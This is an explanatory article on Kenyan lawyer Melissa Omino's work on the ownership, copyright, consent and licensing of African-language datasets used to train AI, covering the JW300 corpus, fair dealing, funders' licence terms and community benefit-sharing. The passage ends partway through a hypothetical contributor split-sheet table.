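# Melissa Omino on copyright, ownership and African language data for AI training

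## Melissa Omino, CIPIT and the rights in a language dataset

Melissa Omino is a Kenyan intellectual property lawyer who directs the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Much of her recent work is about who owns the African-language recordings and texts that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and who should gain when a product built on them makes money.

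She came to these questions from trade law. Her research deals with the intellectual property clauses that developing countries negotiate in trade agreements, according to Creative Commons' profile *Melissa Omino*. At CIPIT she oversees the research of an AI policy hub for Eastern Africa and a data governance centre, with money from the Ford and Hewlett Foundations and Canada's International Development Research Centre, among others. Under her, CIPIT mapped AI applications across Africa as a first step towards working out what makes an AI system African. CIPIT still listed her as director in 2026. She also sits on the board of Creative Commons, the organisation that writes some of the most widely used open licences. Creative Commons announced her appointment in *Welcoming New CC Board Members* (2025) and still listed her as a board member in December 2026. Omino says she likes such licences,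 but she criticises what they do to African data and says African datasets need something different.

In a February 2025 talk, published as *The NOODL license*, Omino argued that language is culture and that culture belongs to the community that has preserved it, so nobody should treat a language as a raw material that is free to take. The slogan that data is the new oil irritates her because someone who drills for oil has to talk to a landowner or a government at most, whereas a language comes from a community of people. In her view, anyone who collects language data and makes money from the result owes that community a return. The return need not be cash, and she wants the community to choose its form.

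This is primarily a moral claim. Omino does not argue that copyright law already makes speakers of African languages the owners of those languages. When African researchers asked her how an American organisation could hold the copyright in the African-language texts they had been using, she told them that this was how the law worked.

Elikplim Sabblah, who advises on AI policy in Ghana for a German development programme, also starts from communal ownership but reaches a different conclusion from Omino. The two spoke on a panel at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript, IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), he argued that proverbs and stories in African tradition belong to the community, not to individuals, so data and models should be open to all. Omino concludes instead that there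 is a duty to give something back. They seem to disagree about who "all" includes. People who keep a tradition going may share it freely among themselves, but that is little evidence of what an outside company may take and sell, and on that narrower point Omino's argument is stronger.

### Why developers need African text and speech

Natural language processing (NLP) means computing with human language, as in translation or speech recognition. Developers train NLP models on large collections of text or audio, and the models usually perform poorly in languages with few examples. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a collection of web text used to train multilingual models. Of its more than 4 billion non-English documents, 13.3 per cent are in Russian and less than 0.5 per cent are in African languages, although Africa has over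 2,000 languages.

Azime and colleagues also compared the amount of text in 14 languages with the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in those languages. Languages with more text tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. They are cautious about this result because the sample is small. Languages with a lot of web text also tend to have more speakers and get more attention from developers, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of the data alone.

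Existing speech data is often religious. *DONDO* (2026) presents speech-recognition models for 27 language varieties, trained mostly on recordings of people reading religious texts aloud. Such recordings exist for unusually many languages and have carefully proofread transcripts, but their vocabulary and tone of voice differ from those of conversation or technical talk. Many languages lack even these recordings. Kenya has more than 60 languages, and over 50 of them have no public digital resources at all, according to a 2024 survey that Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) cite in *AfriVoices-KE*.

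Part of the explanation is that many African languages are mainly spoken. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, add that colonialism and global power structures marginalised even languages with millions of speakers. They also describe a more practical obstacle, which is that state broadcasters and news companies hold a good deal of African-language material and tend to wonder what it might be worth. When data scientists asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language material, it replied that models trained on the material could be commercialised and that the scientists would have to arrange a licence first.

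Masakhane, a research network spread across Africa, is the best-known attempt by African researchers to fill the gap themselves. It had more than 2,000 members by 2024, and its stated aim is to strengthen African NLP by and for Africans. Azime and colleagues belong to it. Masakhane's projects produce datasets that others can reuse. For MasakhaNER, for example, annotators marked the names in African-language texts so that a model could learn to identify them, and MakerereNLP gathered text and speech in languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya.

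The field has grown quickly since. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 734 papers and found that yearly output rose from about 47 in 2019 to more than 207 in 2023. They suspect that community initiatives such as Masakhane, new multilingual resources and dedicated funding drove part of this growth. It has been uneven, with over 70 per cent of the languages appearing in fewer than five papers.

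### The rights in one folk tale

Ownership of a language dataset involves several separate rights. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose Achieng, a 70-year-old storyteller in western Kenya, tells a folk tale about a hare and an elephant in Dholuo, the language of the Luo people. A university in Kisumu organises and pays for the recording, and sends a student, Otieno, to record her on a phone. A team at the university then transcribes the clip and adds it to a dataset with ten thousand others. Real projects are similar. Wanzare and colleagues, for example, used a phone app to collect 723 hours of Dholuo from 1,195 speakers.

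CIPIT's *Copyright Protection in Kenya* (2023) describes copyright as an intellectual property right that protects literary and artistic works. Under Kenya's *Copyright Act* (2001), stories count as literary works whatever their quality, and the author is the person who first made the work. If Achieng reads the tale from a book that somebody wrote in 2015, that writer's copyright covers the wording. If she tells it from memory, nobody can name a first maker. Her phrasing and additions might count as her own work, but a court would have to decide how much she would need to add.

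The recording is a separate work with its own author. Under the Act, the author is the person who arranged for the recording to be made, which points to the university rather than Otieno, who only pressed the button. Omino said more loosely in her talk that whoever makes the recording owns the copyright. That is a fair summary of the copyright in the recording, but it leaves out the performer. Under the Act, someone who declaims a work of folklore is a performer, and performers have their own rights, separate from copyright. Achieng therefore has some legal standing even if she isn't the author of any work here.

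The dataset as a whole may also be protected. Compilations of data, including those on a computer, are literary works too, and a collection of works can qualify if the selection and arrangement of its contents are original. The university's team would hold that right, but it would not give them the rights in the individual clips, just as editing an anthology does not give the editor ownership of the poems.

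All of this concerns works, but Achieng's voice is also information about her. Okorie and Marivate point out that donated voice recordings may count as personal information even when copyright protects the database that contains them. In Kenya, a separate statute, the Data Protection Act of 2019, covers personal information. Wanzare and colleagues labelled their recordings with numbers instead of names and used phone and identity numbers only to pay people. These measures help, but a neighbour would still recognise a speaker's voice.

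The remaining claim is communal. Generations of Luo storytellers passed down the tale, which lawyers would call a traditional cultural expression, and Kenya has had a statute on such material since 2016. Omino extends the claim beyond tales and songs to the language itself. In the real Dholuo collection, agriculture and food is by far the largest topic, with about 223 hours, compared with 33 hours of improvised stories. A farmer who describes her maize in Dholuo is using a language that the Luo have preserved, but she could hardly be called a performer of folklore. Most of what developers want to record is everyday speech like hers, for which a communal claim has the least legal support.

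### Licences and exceptions

A developer has to copy the tale to train a model on it, and under the Kenyan Act even transient storage in a computer counts as making a copy. If copyright protects the material, the developer needs permission from the right holder or the legislature.

A licence is permission from the holder. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, take the definition from an old English judgment, *Thomas v Sorrell*, under which a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". It does not transfer ownership. People can therefore license only what is theirs to permit. The university may let a company copy the recording and the dataset, but it cannot use that licence to sign away Achieng's rights over her personal information, and it has no obvious authority to speak for the Luo.

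A copyright exception is permission from the legislature to use a work in certain ways without the holder's consent. Kenya's main exception, fair dealing, covers purposes that the law lists, including scientific research. Chijioke Okorie, a legal scholar at the University of Pretoria and Omino's frequent collaborator, argues in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research* (2025) that AI research with protected materials held by public bodies needs no copyright licence. If that is right for South Africa, the public broadcaster had no copyright ground for insisting on one. A copyright exception does not affect Achieng's rights under data protection law.

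Makers of datasets rarely negotiate with each user. They usually attach a standard open licence, a ready-made public text that gives everyone the same permissions. Three tools from Creative Commons come up again and again in African NLP:

- CC0 waives all the holder's rights as far as the law allows, so that users need not even name the source. Strictly speaking it is a waiver, though people commonly call it a licence.
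- CC BY allows any use on condition that the user gives credit. MasakhaNER carries it, and so does the Dholuo collection of Wanzare and colleagues.
- CC BY-SA requires credit and adds that anyone who shares an adapted version must do so under the same licence. Masakhane chose it for MakerereNLP.

All of them permit commercial use, and none requires a commercial user to pay. Okorie and Marivate point out that a company may build a product on MakerereNLP, which includes voice recordings that people gave for free, and sell that product back to the same people. Credit would not change much for Achieng either, because under CC BY the company would normally name the university. To address this, Omino wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) with Okorie and others. It requires more of users outside the developing world.

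### Three parties

At the IGF session, Omino named three parties whose interests a fair arrangement would have to balance. The first is the language community, the people who speak a language and have preserved it, in Africa often through a painful history. She holds that the benefits should flow to them. The second is the data community, made up of the developers, linguists and annotators who turn the language into a dataset and deal with the funders. The third is the people who want to use the dataset.

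In the case of the folk tale, this explains much of Omino's complaint. The data community gets the copyright in the recording and the compilation, then licenses them to users. The Luo, whom Omino wants to benefit, take no part in that transaction, and Achieng is involved only as a performer and as a person with a recognisable voice.

The division is approximate. A Dholuo speaker who annotates Dholuo recordings belongs to two of the groups. The users need not be foreign. Deshni Govender, who works for the same German programme in South Africa, reminded the panel that extraction also happens within African countries, under the guise of open collaboration. Funders are not a separate group, although Omino says their grant terms often determine the licence before recording begins.

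How much each party can ask for depends on the dataset's stage. Developers usually look first for existing texts, and copyright and its exceptions determine which of these they may copy. When these texts run out or cannot legally be copied, the data community collects new material from speakers on terms that the speakers and funders accept. Once the dataset is finished, someone has to choose the licence under which others receive it.

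## Using existing texts: copyright and text and data mining

The best-known attempt to build African NLP on existing texts used JW300, a dataset of translated sentences from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination based in the United States. JW300 is a parallel corpus, which pairs sentences in one language with their translations in another (Agić and Vulić, 2019). It covers over 300 languages, with an average of about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Translation models learn from such pairs, and few others existed for many African languages.

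Masakhane used JW300 to train 45 models that translate from English into 32 African languages, according to Okorie, who cites the network's own paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries (EIFL), a library organisation, says Masakhane asked CIPIT for legal advice as interest in the work grew. CIPIT found that a copyright notice on the website expressly ruled out text and data mining (TDM), the use of computers to copy and analyse many works to extract information from them. CIPIT then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, but they declined, and Masakhane dropped the data. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that JW300 is no longer publicly available.

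Later accounts of JW300 disagree about its languages and sources. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (Azunre, Osei and colleagues, 2021) counts 343 languages, of which a little over 100 are African. An undated case study, *Masakhane*, puts the number of African languages at over 300, which is roughly the dataset's total for the whole world. The dataset's own poster, *JW300*, lists the main sources as the denomination's magazines, *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, whereas the case study and Omino both describe the texts as mostly biblical translations. The difference matters slightly for copyright, because some Bible translations are old enough to be out of copyright and recent magazine articles are not.

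The date of the legal advice is also slightly uncertain. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, and the case study both give 2023. However, American University Washington College of Law's programme, *A Right to Research in Africa?*, lists a talk by Omino on Masakhane's rights in the corpus at a conference in January of that year, so CIPIT had probably started work on the question in 2022.

Masakhane had some excuse for not asking earlier. The poster lists the dataset's licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", and Azunre and colleagues thought the data was free for non-commercial use. But Agić and Vulić could license only their own work, not the magazines.

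In her February 2025 talk, Omino told this as a story about ownership. The developers thought about copyright only after they had mined the texts. CIPIT began by reading the website's notice, and Omino then told the developers that they could not use what they had collected because it belonged to a company registered in Pennsylvania. She drew that conclusion directly from the notice. She had been more careful earlier, when Hackett raised whether copyright law could help: "That depends on the jurisdiction". The earlier answer is better, because a legislature may have permitted the use even if the owner does not want it.

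### Where the copying happens

*The Right to Research and Copyright Law in Kenya* (Koros, Kitili and colleagues, 2023), a CIPIT white paper that Omino edited with Angeline Wairegi, divides text and data mining into four steps. Researchers find the relevant documents, convert them into machine-readable form, extract structured data and look for patterns in it.

Nearly every step in creating and using JW300 produced a copy. Agić and Vulić crawled the website, which copied its pages onto their own computers. They cleaned the text, placed each sentence on its own line and matched the sentences across languages, which produced a second, altered copy. Publishing the corpus distributed it, and every Masakhane member who downloaded it made another copy. During training, the computer also held the text temporarily in memory. All this copying took place whether or not the finished models could reproduce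 a sentence from a magazine.

Some scholars whom Koros and colleagues cite would excuse such copying altogether, because they see it as incidental to something like reading, which has never required a licence. Someone who learns Zulu by reading issues of *Watchtower*, for example, owes the publisher nothing. I find the analogy appealing as policy, but the argument would be hard to win in Kenya, where even transient storage counts as a copy under the Copyright Act. Okorie thinks that annotating texts may also amount to adapting them, and adaptation is a separate exclusive right under copyright law.

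### Would Kenyan law have allowed it?

A Kenyan developer in Masakhane's position would have to rely on fair dealing. The Second Schedule of the Copyright Act permits fair dealing for scientific research, private use, criticism or review, and the reporting of current events, if the user acknowledges the author. The Act defines neither "fair" nor "scientific research", so Koros and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether mining qualifies.

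For the meaning of research, they cite the guidelines of Kenya's science commission, which cover any investigation, academic or not, that collects information and leads to new knowledge, including marketing surveys. Training a translation model would easily qualify, but the commission wrote its definition for licensing researchers, and a court would not have to apply it to copyright.

Koros and colleagues summarise the one important judgment on fairness, *Communications Commission of Kenya v Royal Media Services* (2014). When Kenya moved to digital television, a "must-carry" rule required signal distributors to include a minimum number of free-to-air Kenyan channels. Three broadcasters sued, alleging that others were unlawfully rebroadcasting their signals. They lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the Supreme Court, which held that the rebroadcasting was fair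 dealing. Because Kenya had no definition of fair dealing, the court borrowed six factors for judging fairness from a Canadian case about a law library's photocopies, *CCH Canadian v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004).

No court has applied these factors to JW300. The Canadian decisions that Okorie discusses give some idea of how they might come out:

1. Purpose of the dealing. Masakhane wanted translation tools for neglected languages, and the Canadian court read "research" generously enough to include lawyers' work for paying clients. This favours Masakhane, though less so anyone who sells the resulting model.
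2. Character of the dealing. Canadian judges were comfortable with single, temporary copies. A researcher who downloads the texts, trains a model and deletes them is close to that. Offering the whole corpus for public download is not.
3. Amount. JW300 took practically everything on the website, which counts against it. Okorie would give this factor little weight, because training needs whole texts and draws out patterns, not the writers' expression.
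4. Alternatives. For African languages, only the Bible offered a larger body of text. This is probably Masakhane's strongest point.
5. Nature of the work. The magazines were published and free to read online, so nobody was exposing private material.
6. Effect on the work. A translation model is a poor substitute for a magazine. The publisher might claim to have lost a licence fee, but it had refused to grant a licence.

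Non-commercial training looks defensible to me, but republishing the corpus much less so. This would have helped little in practice, because developers everywhere needed to be able to download JW300 for it to be as useful as it was, and a network of volunteers could not realistically have fought a test case.

Relying on the 2014 judgment is also risky. It concerned broadcasters operating under a regulatory duty, and rebroadcasting whole channels is hard to fit under any purpose in the Second Schedule. Koros and colleagues cite the legal scholar Victor Nzomo, who reads the judgment as an unacknowledged move from fair dealing to fair use, the open-ended American approach in which a court weighs factors without first checking a list of purposes. Nzomo thinks the ruling binds Kenya's lower courts but conflicts with the wording of the Act and with Kenya's treaty obligations. A developer who relied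 on it could expect the other side to make the same argument.

### Exceptions elsewhere, and contracts that override them

Several jurisdictions have answered the question in legislation. The table draws on Koros and colleagues, the *Masakhane* case study, Okorie, and an earlier CIPIT article, *The Role of Copyright Law in Text and Data Mining Research*.

| Place | Who may mine, and for what | Main condition |
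|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anyone, including companies, for data analysis | No requirement of lawful access |
| Singapore | Anyone, including companies, for computational data analysis | Lawful access to the work |
| European Union, research rule | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Contracts cannot remove the right |
| European Union, general rule | Anyone, for any purpose | The right holder can opt out |
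| Nigeria | Open list of purposes, including non-commercial research | The use must be fair |
| South Africa (1978 Act) | Research or private study | The use must be fair |
| Kenya | Scientific research | The use must be fair |

Japan would have been the easiest place to train on JW300. In the European Union, a university laboratory could have used the research rule, but a loose network such as Masakhane might not have counted as a research organisation. Otherwise the general rule would have applied, and the website's notice would probably have worked as an opt-out. According to the case study, German case law accepts an express reservation in a website's terms as enough to exclude commercial mining. Koros and colleagues also present Estonia and Germany as models, but the provisions they quote date from 2017, before the EU directive that created the research and general rules.

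Fair use in the United States is more flexible and less certain. Okorie cites *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which a federal court found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, and *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, in which another court ruled against a company that had used a publisher's material to build a competing legal search tool. Masakhane's situation looks more like the first case, since its models did not compete with the magazines.

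A contract, such as a website's terms of use or a database subscription, may forbid something that a copyright exception would permit. Lawyers call this contract override. The *Masakhane* case study argues that the Witnesses' terms did this, so that Masakhane faced stricter limits even where an exception might have applied. That seems too strong, because a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, and JW300 was also available from OPUS, a public collection of parallel texts. Someone who downloaded it there may never have visited the Witnesses' website or accepted its terms. Copyright would still have bound that person, but they could also have relied on any exception that applied.

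Contract override is a greater risk for the next project because its members will have to collect texts from websites themselves. Its effect also varies by country, so the rules for using the same file may differ for network members in Nairobi, Lagos and Pretoria.

### CIPIT's survey and proposals

For the white paper, CIPIT reviewed Kenyan law, compared Kenya with South Africa and surveyed people who work with data. The team picked people in relevant jobs, aimed for 30 to 50 responses and received 34. About three quarters of the respondents did text and data mining, and the others used AI tools in their research.

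Of the 34 respondents, 56 per cent thought that copyright law affected mining, AI or machine learning, 23 per cent thought it did not and 21 per cent did not know. Eighty-five per cent said the law should let researchers copy works for non-commercial analysis if they acknowledge the owner, while 12 per cent disagreed. Some who disagreed worried that others would build products on the copied data, or that acknowledgement was too little compensation.

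Only 18 per cent of respondents, about six people, knew of fair dealing, the copyright exception on which their work might depend. The white paper contradicts itself on this point, giving the share who were aware as 18 per cent in one sentence and 82 per cent in the next, but the shorter policy brief on the same study, *Right to Research and Copyright Law in Kenya*, makes clear that 82 per cent were unaware. Of the respondents who did not know of it, 28 per cent bought or licensed their data. Many of the others took whatever they could reach online, and some did not know whether copyright covered it.

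We can't generalise from these figures to all Kenyan developers. Even in a random sample of 34, the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. The survey does show that some working practitioners did not know about the rule, which is enough to justify publishing guidance. The 85 per cent is weaker evidence for changing the law, because most respondents would benefit from the change. Their views were also not very settled, since most recommended more protection for owners when CIPIT asked how copyright could promote research.

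CIPIT then presented its findings to a meeting of 17 people, primarily researchers. It reports that 70 per cent agreed that Kenya lacks a clear and flexible exception for mining, while 14 per cent thought the current one was suitable and 14 per cent were unsure. The meeting helped check whether the findings made sense to people in the field, but publishers and broadcasters might have answered differently.

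Koros and colleagues make four main proposals for copyright law. (Omino edited the paper, but the proposals are theirs.)

- Parliament would insert "such as" before the list of fair dealing purposes, so that courts could accept purposes that the Act does not name.
- The Act would define "fair" by the six factors from the 2014 judgment, and would also define "scientific research".
- The Act would gain a specific exception for mining, like those of Japan and Singapore.
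- The Kenya Copyright Board, the regulator, would explain how the existing research exception applies to mining.

The first would do little for a project like Masakhane's, since research is already on the list, but it would matter more to a start-up. The specific exception would do the most. The guidance would be the quickest because it needs no new statute, but it would not bind a court. The proposed amendments do not include a ban on contract override, so even if Kenya copied Japan's exception, a developer could still face a website whose terms forbid mining.

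### The rights holders' side, and public broadcasters

Hutchinson and Okorie report the Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal but give no reason for it, and it may not have been about money. Hutchinson observes that NLP researchers tend to treat religious texts just as data, although the translators often meant to win followers. A religious publisher may reasonably dislike having its words used for a purpose it didn't choose. Omino should have some sympathy with this, since she makes a similar claim for communities whose language others collect.

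The commercial case is easier to document. Writing, translating and broadcasting cost money, and if developers may copy the results for free, the owner loses a possible source of income. Okorie acknowledges that courts consider the market for licences, and that AI systems can flood a market with competing work even when they copy no particular item. A wide exception also helps large foreign companies at least as much as African researchers, which may be awkward for anyone who wants to set conditions on the use of African datasets.

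The SABC, the South African public broadcaster that insisted on a licence, has made this argument in practice. A data science group at the University of Pretoria had been asking for several years to use its news content to build NLP tools. A former board member told the January 2023 conference that the SABC drew about 80 per cent of its income from commercial sources and only 3 per cent from the state, so staff might fear giving away future revenue. After the group sent a formal proposal that April, the SABC was willing to grant a free licence, but it wanted to own any translations the tools produced and any annotated datasets that could make money. The group had planned to release its datasets for other researchers to use, so a free licence on these terms was of limited value to it.

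Okorie argues that the group needed no licence because it was doing research at a public university, turning news into training data for tools that the SABC did not offer. Okorie accepts that a licensing market for the broadcaster's content could exist, but holds that a public broadcaster should not exploit it at the expense of research, since its mandate is to make material in South African languages widely available. The argument also covers Nigerian public broadcasters.

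I think Okorie is right about non-commercial research, where the SABC has little to lose. The appeal to the public mandate is less convincing, because a mandate does not fund a newsroom. Okorie also keeps the claim narrow, leaving open the position of researchers outside public institutions and advising that the resulting datasets be released under licences for non-commercial research. A group that released them under CC BY, as much of African NLP does, would give up that safeguard. The appeal to a public mandate also does not help with JW300, whose owner is a private religious body.

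Okorie and CIPIT write from the researchers' perspective. EIFL paid for the white paper with support from Arcadia, a charitable fund that also supported Okorie's article through a project on the right to research. The funding doesn't determine whether their legal reasoning is sound, but publishers would probably contest much of that reasoning, especially the claim that copying whole works is fair.

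### The state of reform

South Africa has gone further than Kenya towards changing its law. Its Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, with an open list of purposes and four factors that courts must consider. The National Assembly passed a version in September 2022, and Parliament later finished its work on the bill. When Okorie's article appeared in September 2025, the Constitutional Court still had to decide whether the bill was constitutional. Okorie expects fair use to strengthen the case for university research but to favour commercial mining less.

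The only Kenyan reform identified in the white paper was the Intellectual Property Bill of 2020, which would merge the country's intellectual property laws and agencies. Koros and colleagues could not establish what had become of it by 2023. The bill would have done little for text and data mining anyway, because it largely repeated existing law and referred to a schedule of exceptions that the drafters had not supplied. Both countries' reforms were unfinished at those dates, so anyone planning a project in either one would need to check the current statute.

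Masakhane did not wait for legislators, and turned to collecting language data of its own.

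## Collecting new language data: ownership, consent and funders' terms

A team that collects new recordings usually owns the copyright in them, so it avoids the problem that ended Masakhane's use of JW300. In Omino's view, ownership is still a problem, because the rights go to whoever makes the recording and the community that supplied the voices owns nothing by default.

### What speakers keep under Kenyan law

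Kenyan copyright law largely supports her view. Under the Copyright Act, which Kenya Law publishes, the owner of a recording controls who may copy it, distribute it or put it online, and the Act gives none of these rights to a language community. The project team can also lose the copyright, because the Act transfers copyright in a commissioned work to whoever commissioned it unless the parties agree otherwise. If a company commissioned a Kenyan university to record 500 hours of Dholuo and the contract did not mention ownership, the company would own the copyright. A research grant is not obviously a commission, but it comes close when the funder orders a particular dataset, so the grant agreement should state who owns the copyright.

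Some speakers have more control than Omino's short version suggests. Achieng, the storyteller in the earlier example, has a performer's rights, as would someone who read a literary passage aloud. A farmer chatting about her maize does not. For fifty years, anyone who wants to copy a recording of a performance for a purpose the performer didn't agree to needs new permission. If Achieng had agreed to a recording for school radio, she could object to the university later copying it to train a speech model.

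If a copyright licence does not state how long it lasts, the Act ends it after three years. So if a storyteller invented her own tale and signed a consent form with no stated period, the project might then lose permission to copy it.

### What the funder decides

Recording thousands of hours of speech is expensive, and the grants that pay for it come with conditions. Omino said many funders, which she did not name, require CC0.

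The Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine learning datasets in low- and middle-income countries, does not fit that description. Its backers include the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the German government. Under Lacuna Fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2023), amended that January, the grantee owns the dataset and should prefer a permissive licence such as CC BY or CC BY-SA. An advisory panel can allow stricter terms case by case, for example to protect privacy or prevent harm. Lacuna Fund's *Request for Proposals* (2020) for African language datasets had similar terms. Applicants were expected to use CC BY or a similar licence and to justify anything more restrictive.

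One funder's policy cannot refute a claim about many funders, but Okorie and Omino's article doesn't provide a count either. It includes a fictional story, drawing on conversations with African practitioners, in which a fund puts CC0 on a dataset without asking the people who made it. At the IGF session, Deshni Govender mentioned a Google grant to Ghana NLP, a Ghanaian language technology group, that came with few conditions, so funders' terms evidently vary. For Omino's purposes, though, CC BY is only a small improvement on CC0, because it requires users to credit the creators but not to pay them.

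The timing of Lacuna Fund's licensing decision may matter more than which licence it prefers. Its *Guidance for Dataset Hosting and Documentation* (2022), updated in 2024, asks applicants to request any exception in their proposal, and the fund then writes it into the contract. The 2020 call was open for about six weeks. Few teams could have consulted speakers of several languages in that time, so most would have had to choose a licence before asking the people they meant to record. A grantee can go back to the fund if circumstances change materially, but the dataset has to be public by the end of the grant, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded after that.

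CIPIT has worked with projects on these terms. According to Masakhane's *Lacuna Fund* page, the Masakhane consortium submitted six proposals for language datasets and won funding for four. CIPIT was the consortium's legal partner, while two other organisations handled operations and ethics. The page names CIPIT but not Omino, and a legal partner does not necessarily choose the licence.

Okorie and Omino list four Masakhane projects with their licences. MasakhaNER, Masakhane MT (a collection of African research translated into six languages) and NaijaNLP (texts and word lists for detecting sentiment and hate speech) use CC BY, while MakerereNLP uses CC BY-SA. These are probably the four projects that Lacuna funded, since the number matches and they use the licences Lacuna prefers. However, Okorie and Omino cite Masakhane's general list of projects and do not say who funded these four.

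The 2020 call also excluded support for building models or applications. This fits Omino's complaint at the IGF that outsiders pay Africans to collect data but not to develop models. She wants African governments and investors to fund the work so that they can set the terms.

### Ownership instead of consent

Omino told the IGF panel that owning data and consenting to its use are "two completely different things". Someone asked for consent can accept or refuse a project that others have designed, while an owner can set the terms and revisit them later.

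Under Omino's proposal, which she herself called a utopia, a project would ask the community whether the data served its collective interest before asking any individual to sign. The project would ask permission again before sharing the data further. The community could veto harmful applications, or take its data back and place it elsewhere. Regular public audits would check compliance, with penalties for anyone who broke the agreement. If anyone made a profit, the community would get a benefit of its choice, such as a share of the money, training, infrastructure or early access to the product.

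In her view, individual consent isn't enough because language data affects people who never signed anything. A speech recogniser trained on the 1,195 people in the Dholuo collection would also work, more or less, on other Dholuo speakers, including any who had refused to take part. If the police used it to search phone calls, the volunteers would have exposed the other speakers too. This is the strongest argument for making the decision collectively, and it holds whether or not anybody can own a language.

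Omino has also become more specific about what individuals should agree to. In a talk summarised in CIPIT's *AI, IP and Indigenous Knowledge in Kenya* (2026), she argued that consent to record does not include consent to publish, to train models or to deploy a commercial system. The performer's right in the Copyright Act already works a little like this, but only for performers. The talk took up the question of her 2023 chapter with Angeline Wairegi, *Just Because You Can Doesn't Mean You Should*, which covers the case for and against using AI to curate and preserve indigenous knowledge in Kenya. She said in 2026 that capturing knowledge as data does not mean that anyone has safeguarded it.

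Current practice falls between the extremes. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Chenai Chair, who works on African language data, complains that collectors gather data from people who are not sure how it will be used. African Next Voices, a large speech collection project, says it obtains informed consent, pays fairly and sets clear terms on data rights (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). Lacuna's 2020 call required applicants to explain how they would tell contributors about possible future uses. These measures protect individuals, but telling people about future uses is a weaker protection than the separate permissions Omino wants. Without separate permissions, a speaker who is happy to help researchers but objects to commercial use may have to accept both or not take part.

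Omino says her proposals reflect what community members have told her. CIPIT and the University of Victoria have been consulting language communities. At the IGF, she reported that most of the people she had spoken to wanted something sustainable that everybody could use, which royalties did not quite provide. She did not say how many there were or how she had chosen them, and CIPIT does not seem to have published the results. Her account is useful evidence of what some people want, but it is not yet enough to design a benefit scheme.

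At the same session, Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University, who leads the Dholuo collection, said that when her team asked people what they wanted AI to do with their language, they tended to reply that it was just their language. They became interested once the team explained the possibilities. (The transcript attributes these remarks to another speaker, but the moderator had put the question to Wanzare.) A community therefore needs some teaching before it can define a benefit, and whoever does the teaching will influence the answer.

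### Does the 2016 Act cover a language?

Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 comes closest to giving communities what Omino wants, and she relied on it in her 2026 talk. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the 2016 text but marks it as superseded, so amendments may have changed some details.

Under the Act, anyone who wants to record a protected cultural expression, put it online or make a derivative work from it needs the owners' prior informed consent, and the owners must consult their members before they authorise the use. A derivative work is any creation or innovation "based upon or derived from" such material, which seems wide enough to include a model trained on folk tales. Commercial use of a derivative work requires an agreement to share the benefits. The benefits can be non-monetary and depend on what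 the community prefers, much as Omino asks. Unauthorised use outside the customary setting can bring a fine of up to a million shillings, five years in prison or both.

It is doubtful that any of this applies to everyday Dholuo. The best argument that it does is that the definition of cultural expressions lists "words" alongside stories, legends and riddles. A common language is also one of the attributes that can make a group a community under the Act. But an expression must meet several criteria together, including that it comes from creative and cumulative intellectual activity and that the community has passed it down for purposes such as ritual, storytelling or recreation. Achieng's tale of the hare and the elephant easily qualifies, but a farmer's new remark about yesterday's rain does not, because the community has not passed it down.

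The Act also protects words less than stories. It requires the government to create mechanisms against the unauthorised copying of cultural expressions "other than words, signs, names and symbols". For words, it bans uses that insult the community or falsely suggest a connection with it. The general rule on consent has no such exclusion, so the drafting is inconsistent. The more sensible reading is that the Act protects particular expressions and leaves the language itself free to use. If every Dholuo word needed communal consent, a newspaper might need permission to publish in Dholuo, and Parliament can hardly have intended that.

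The content of the farmer's recording may matter more than its language. The Act separately protects traditional knowledge, including agricultural and medical knowledge passed down through generations. If she explains how her grandmother stored seed, the recording may need the community's consent. Farming and food is the largest topic in the Dholuo collection, so avoiding folk tales does not ensure that a project avoids protected knowledge. Someone who knows the tradition would have to sort the clips.

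Kariuki (2019) raises a more basic doubt in *Notion of 'Ownership' in IP*, a paper from Omino's own university, arguing that intellectual property law suits traditional ecological knowledge badly, partly because it rests on ideas of ownership. Omino might accept some of this, since at the IGF she also spoke of communities as "collective data stewards", and a steward can refuse a harmful use without claiming to own every sentence in the language. A version of her proposal based on stewardship would suit everyday speech better, though Kenya would still need a new law to make it binding.

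### Dividing the shares

The copyright in a dataset often ends up with one institution, even when other people clearly contributed. The African Dataset Creation Split Sheet is meant to record who did what. Okorie explains it in *Participatory research and joint authorship/production of African datasets* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat. Songwriters use split sheets to list each contributor and agree on each person's percentage share. Without one, joint authors of a song would probably have to share royalties equally, or one of them might take everything.

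Imagine that Achieng and 39 other storytellers record a small collection of tales, and that a company later offers a million shillings to use it. The sheet might look like this:

| Contributor | Contribution | Share | Part of the fee (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieng and 39 other storytellers | Told the tales | 40% | 400,000 |
| Otieno and four other students | Recorded and transcribed them | 25% | 250,000 |
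| University team | Planned the project and checked the data | 25% | 250,000 |
| Luo community fund | Preservation of the tales and the language | 10% | 100,000 |

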